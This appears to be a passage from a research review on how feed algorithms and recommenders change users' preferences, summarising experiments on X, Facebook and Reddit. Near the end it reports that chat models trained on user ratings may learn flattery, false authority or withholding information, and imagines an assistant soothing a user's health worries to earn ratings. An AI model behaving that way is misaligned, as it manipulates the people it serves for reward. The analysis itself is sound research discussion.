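Field experiments can show whether a feed changes the people who use it. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American X users to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week to show them either fewer or more posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes.

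*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings that promoted constructive posts or reliable news. Its 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed.

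| Change to the feed | Behaviour | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm switched on | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations; more conservative activists followed | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X's algorithm switched off | No significant change | No significant change |
| Fewer hostile posts on X | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, out of 100 |
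| More hostile posts on X | No significant change | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Five constructive rankings, averaged | Slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Celebrity sleep reminders | Late-night use up 14.75%, total use up 2.18% | Inferred from behaviour |

Switching X's algorithm on changed users' behaviour and some of their attitudes, but switching it off changed neither. Gauthier and his co-authors suggest that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see in the chronological feed. This could also explain why replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on political attitudes, although it reduced engagement. However, people who had chosen X's chronological feed before the experiment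 may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

The sleep reminders had the clearest effect on behaviour, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and his co-authors argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that the reminders revealed a taste these users already had, which the recommender learned from their response. But if the videos had created the taste, users would also have responded more, and the recommender would also have shown them more celebrities. It is therefore hard to tell from clicks alone whether a system has discovered a taste or produced it.

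Piccardi and his co-authors found that attitudes changed without a measurable change in engagement. Optimising engagement would therefore have done little to favour or discourage these shifts.

The constructive rankings had small effects, and Stray and colleagues found none on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. They take the extra time participants spent on X as a sign that a ranking can sometimes benefit society without reducing a platform's profit. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so a ranking that benefits society might still be somewhat worse for users.

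These experiments show that a feed can change people, at least a little. None of them tested whether a recommender gets more engagement by making its users easier to serve, so the strongest evidence for that incentive still comes from simulations.

### Asking users what they want

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences by asking 806 Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the latest tweets from accounts they followed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political choices less (by 0.18 standard deviations). *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that news feeds young adults arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did.

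Both studies found a proxy gap between engagement and what users say they want. They didn't follow users over time, so they are not evidence of target drift.

Ranking posts by stated preferences may bring its own problems. When Milli and her co-authors simulated this, users saw less anger and hostility, but mainly because they saw fewer posts from the other political side. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what people wanted. Participants preferred these feeds 40 per cent of the time and a baseline feed 38 per cent. An algorithm also influences whom people follow and what they become used to, so a survey of long-standing users may record tastes that the platform helped to create.

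Chat models raise a similar problem, since developers often train them on people's ratings of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this with judging by final preferences, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Training may therefore reward flattery, false authority or hiding information. Researchers have documented flattery in language models, but this doesn't show that the models change their users' preferences. The experiments in which models learned to win over simulated audiences don't show this either, because those audiences' tastes stayed fixed.

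### When influence is welcome

Many people want their preferences to change. A student may take a music course to enjoy pieces that now sound dull, and a patient may see a therapist to stop wanting a drink. In the first example, B could be string quartets or conspiracy videos, and the numbers would be the same. Carroll and his co-authors point out that a different story about Bob, with the same mathematics, can make the influence seem desirable. A designer who knows only how much people value each option therefore can't tell whether a system is teaching its users or manipulating them.

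One way to tell acceptable changes in what users want from objectionable ones is by how they came about. Most people would accept a change that resulted from good evidence and object to one that depended on deceit. Repeated exposure is harder to classify, because people come to love both string quartets and advertising jingles this way.

Designers can also ask whether the system had an incentive to cause the change. Krueger and his co-authors distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often favour the first, because it leaves people free to change their minds in response to good arguments. Designers also don't have to decide which preferences are best. But this approach would not prevent accidental shifts, such as those that Piccardi and his co-authors produced without affecting engagement.

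A third approach is to ask people in advance how they want to be influenced. Carroll and his co-authors imagine Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her earlier instruction was a preference about her later preferences, but respecting her autonomy might mean letting her withdraw it. The case for obeying the new request is much weaker if the assistant has spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health because doing so earned it higher ratings.
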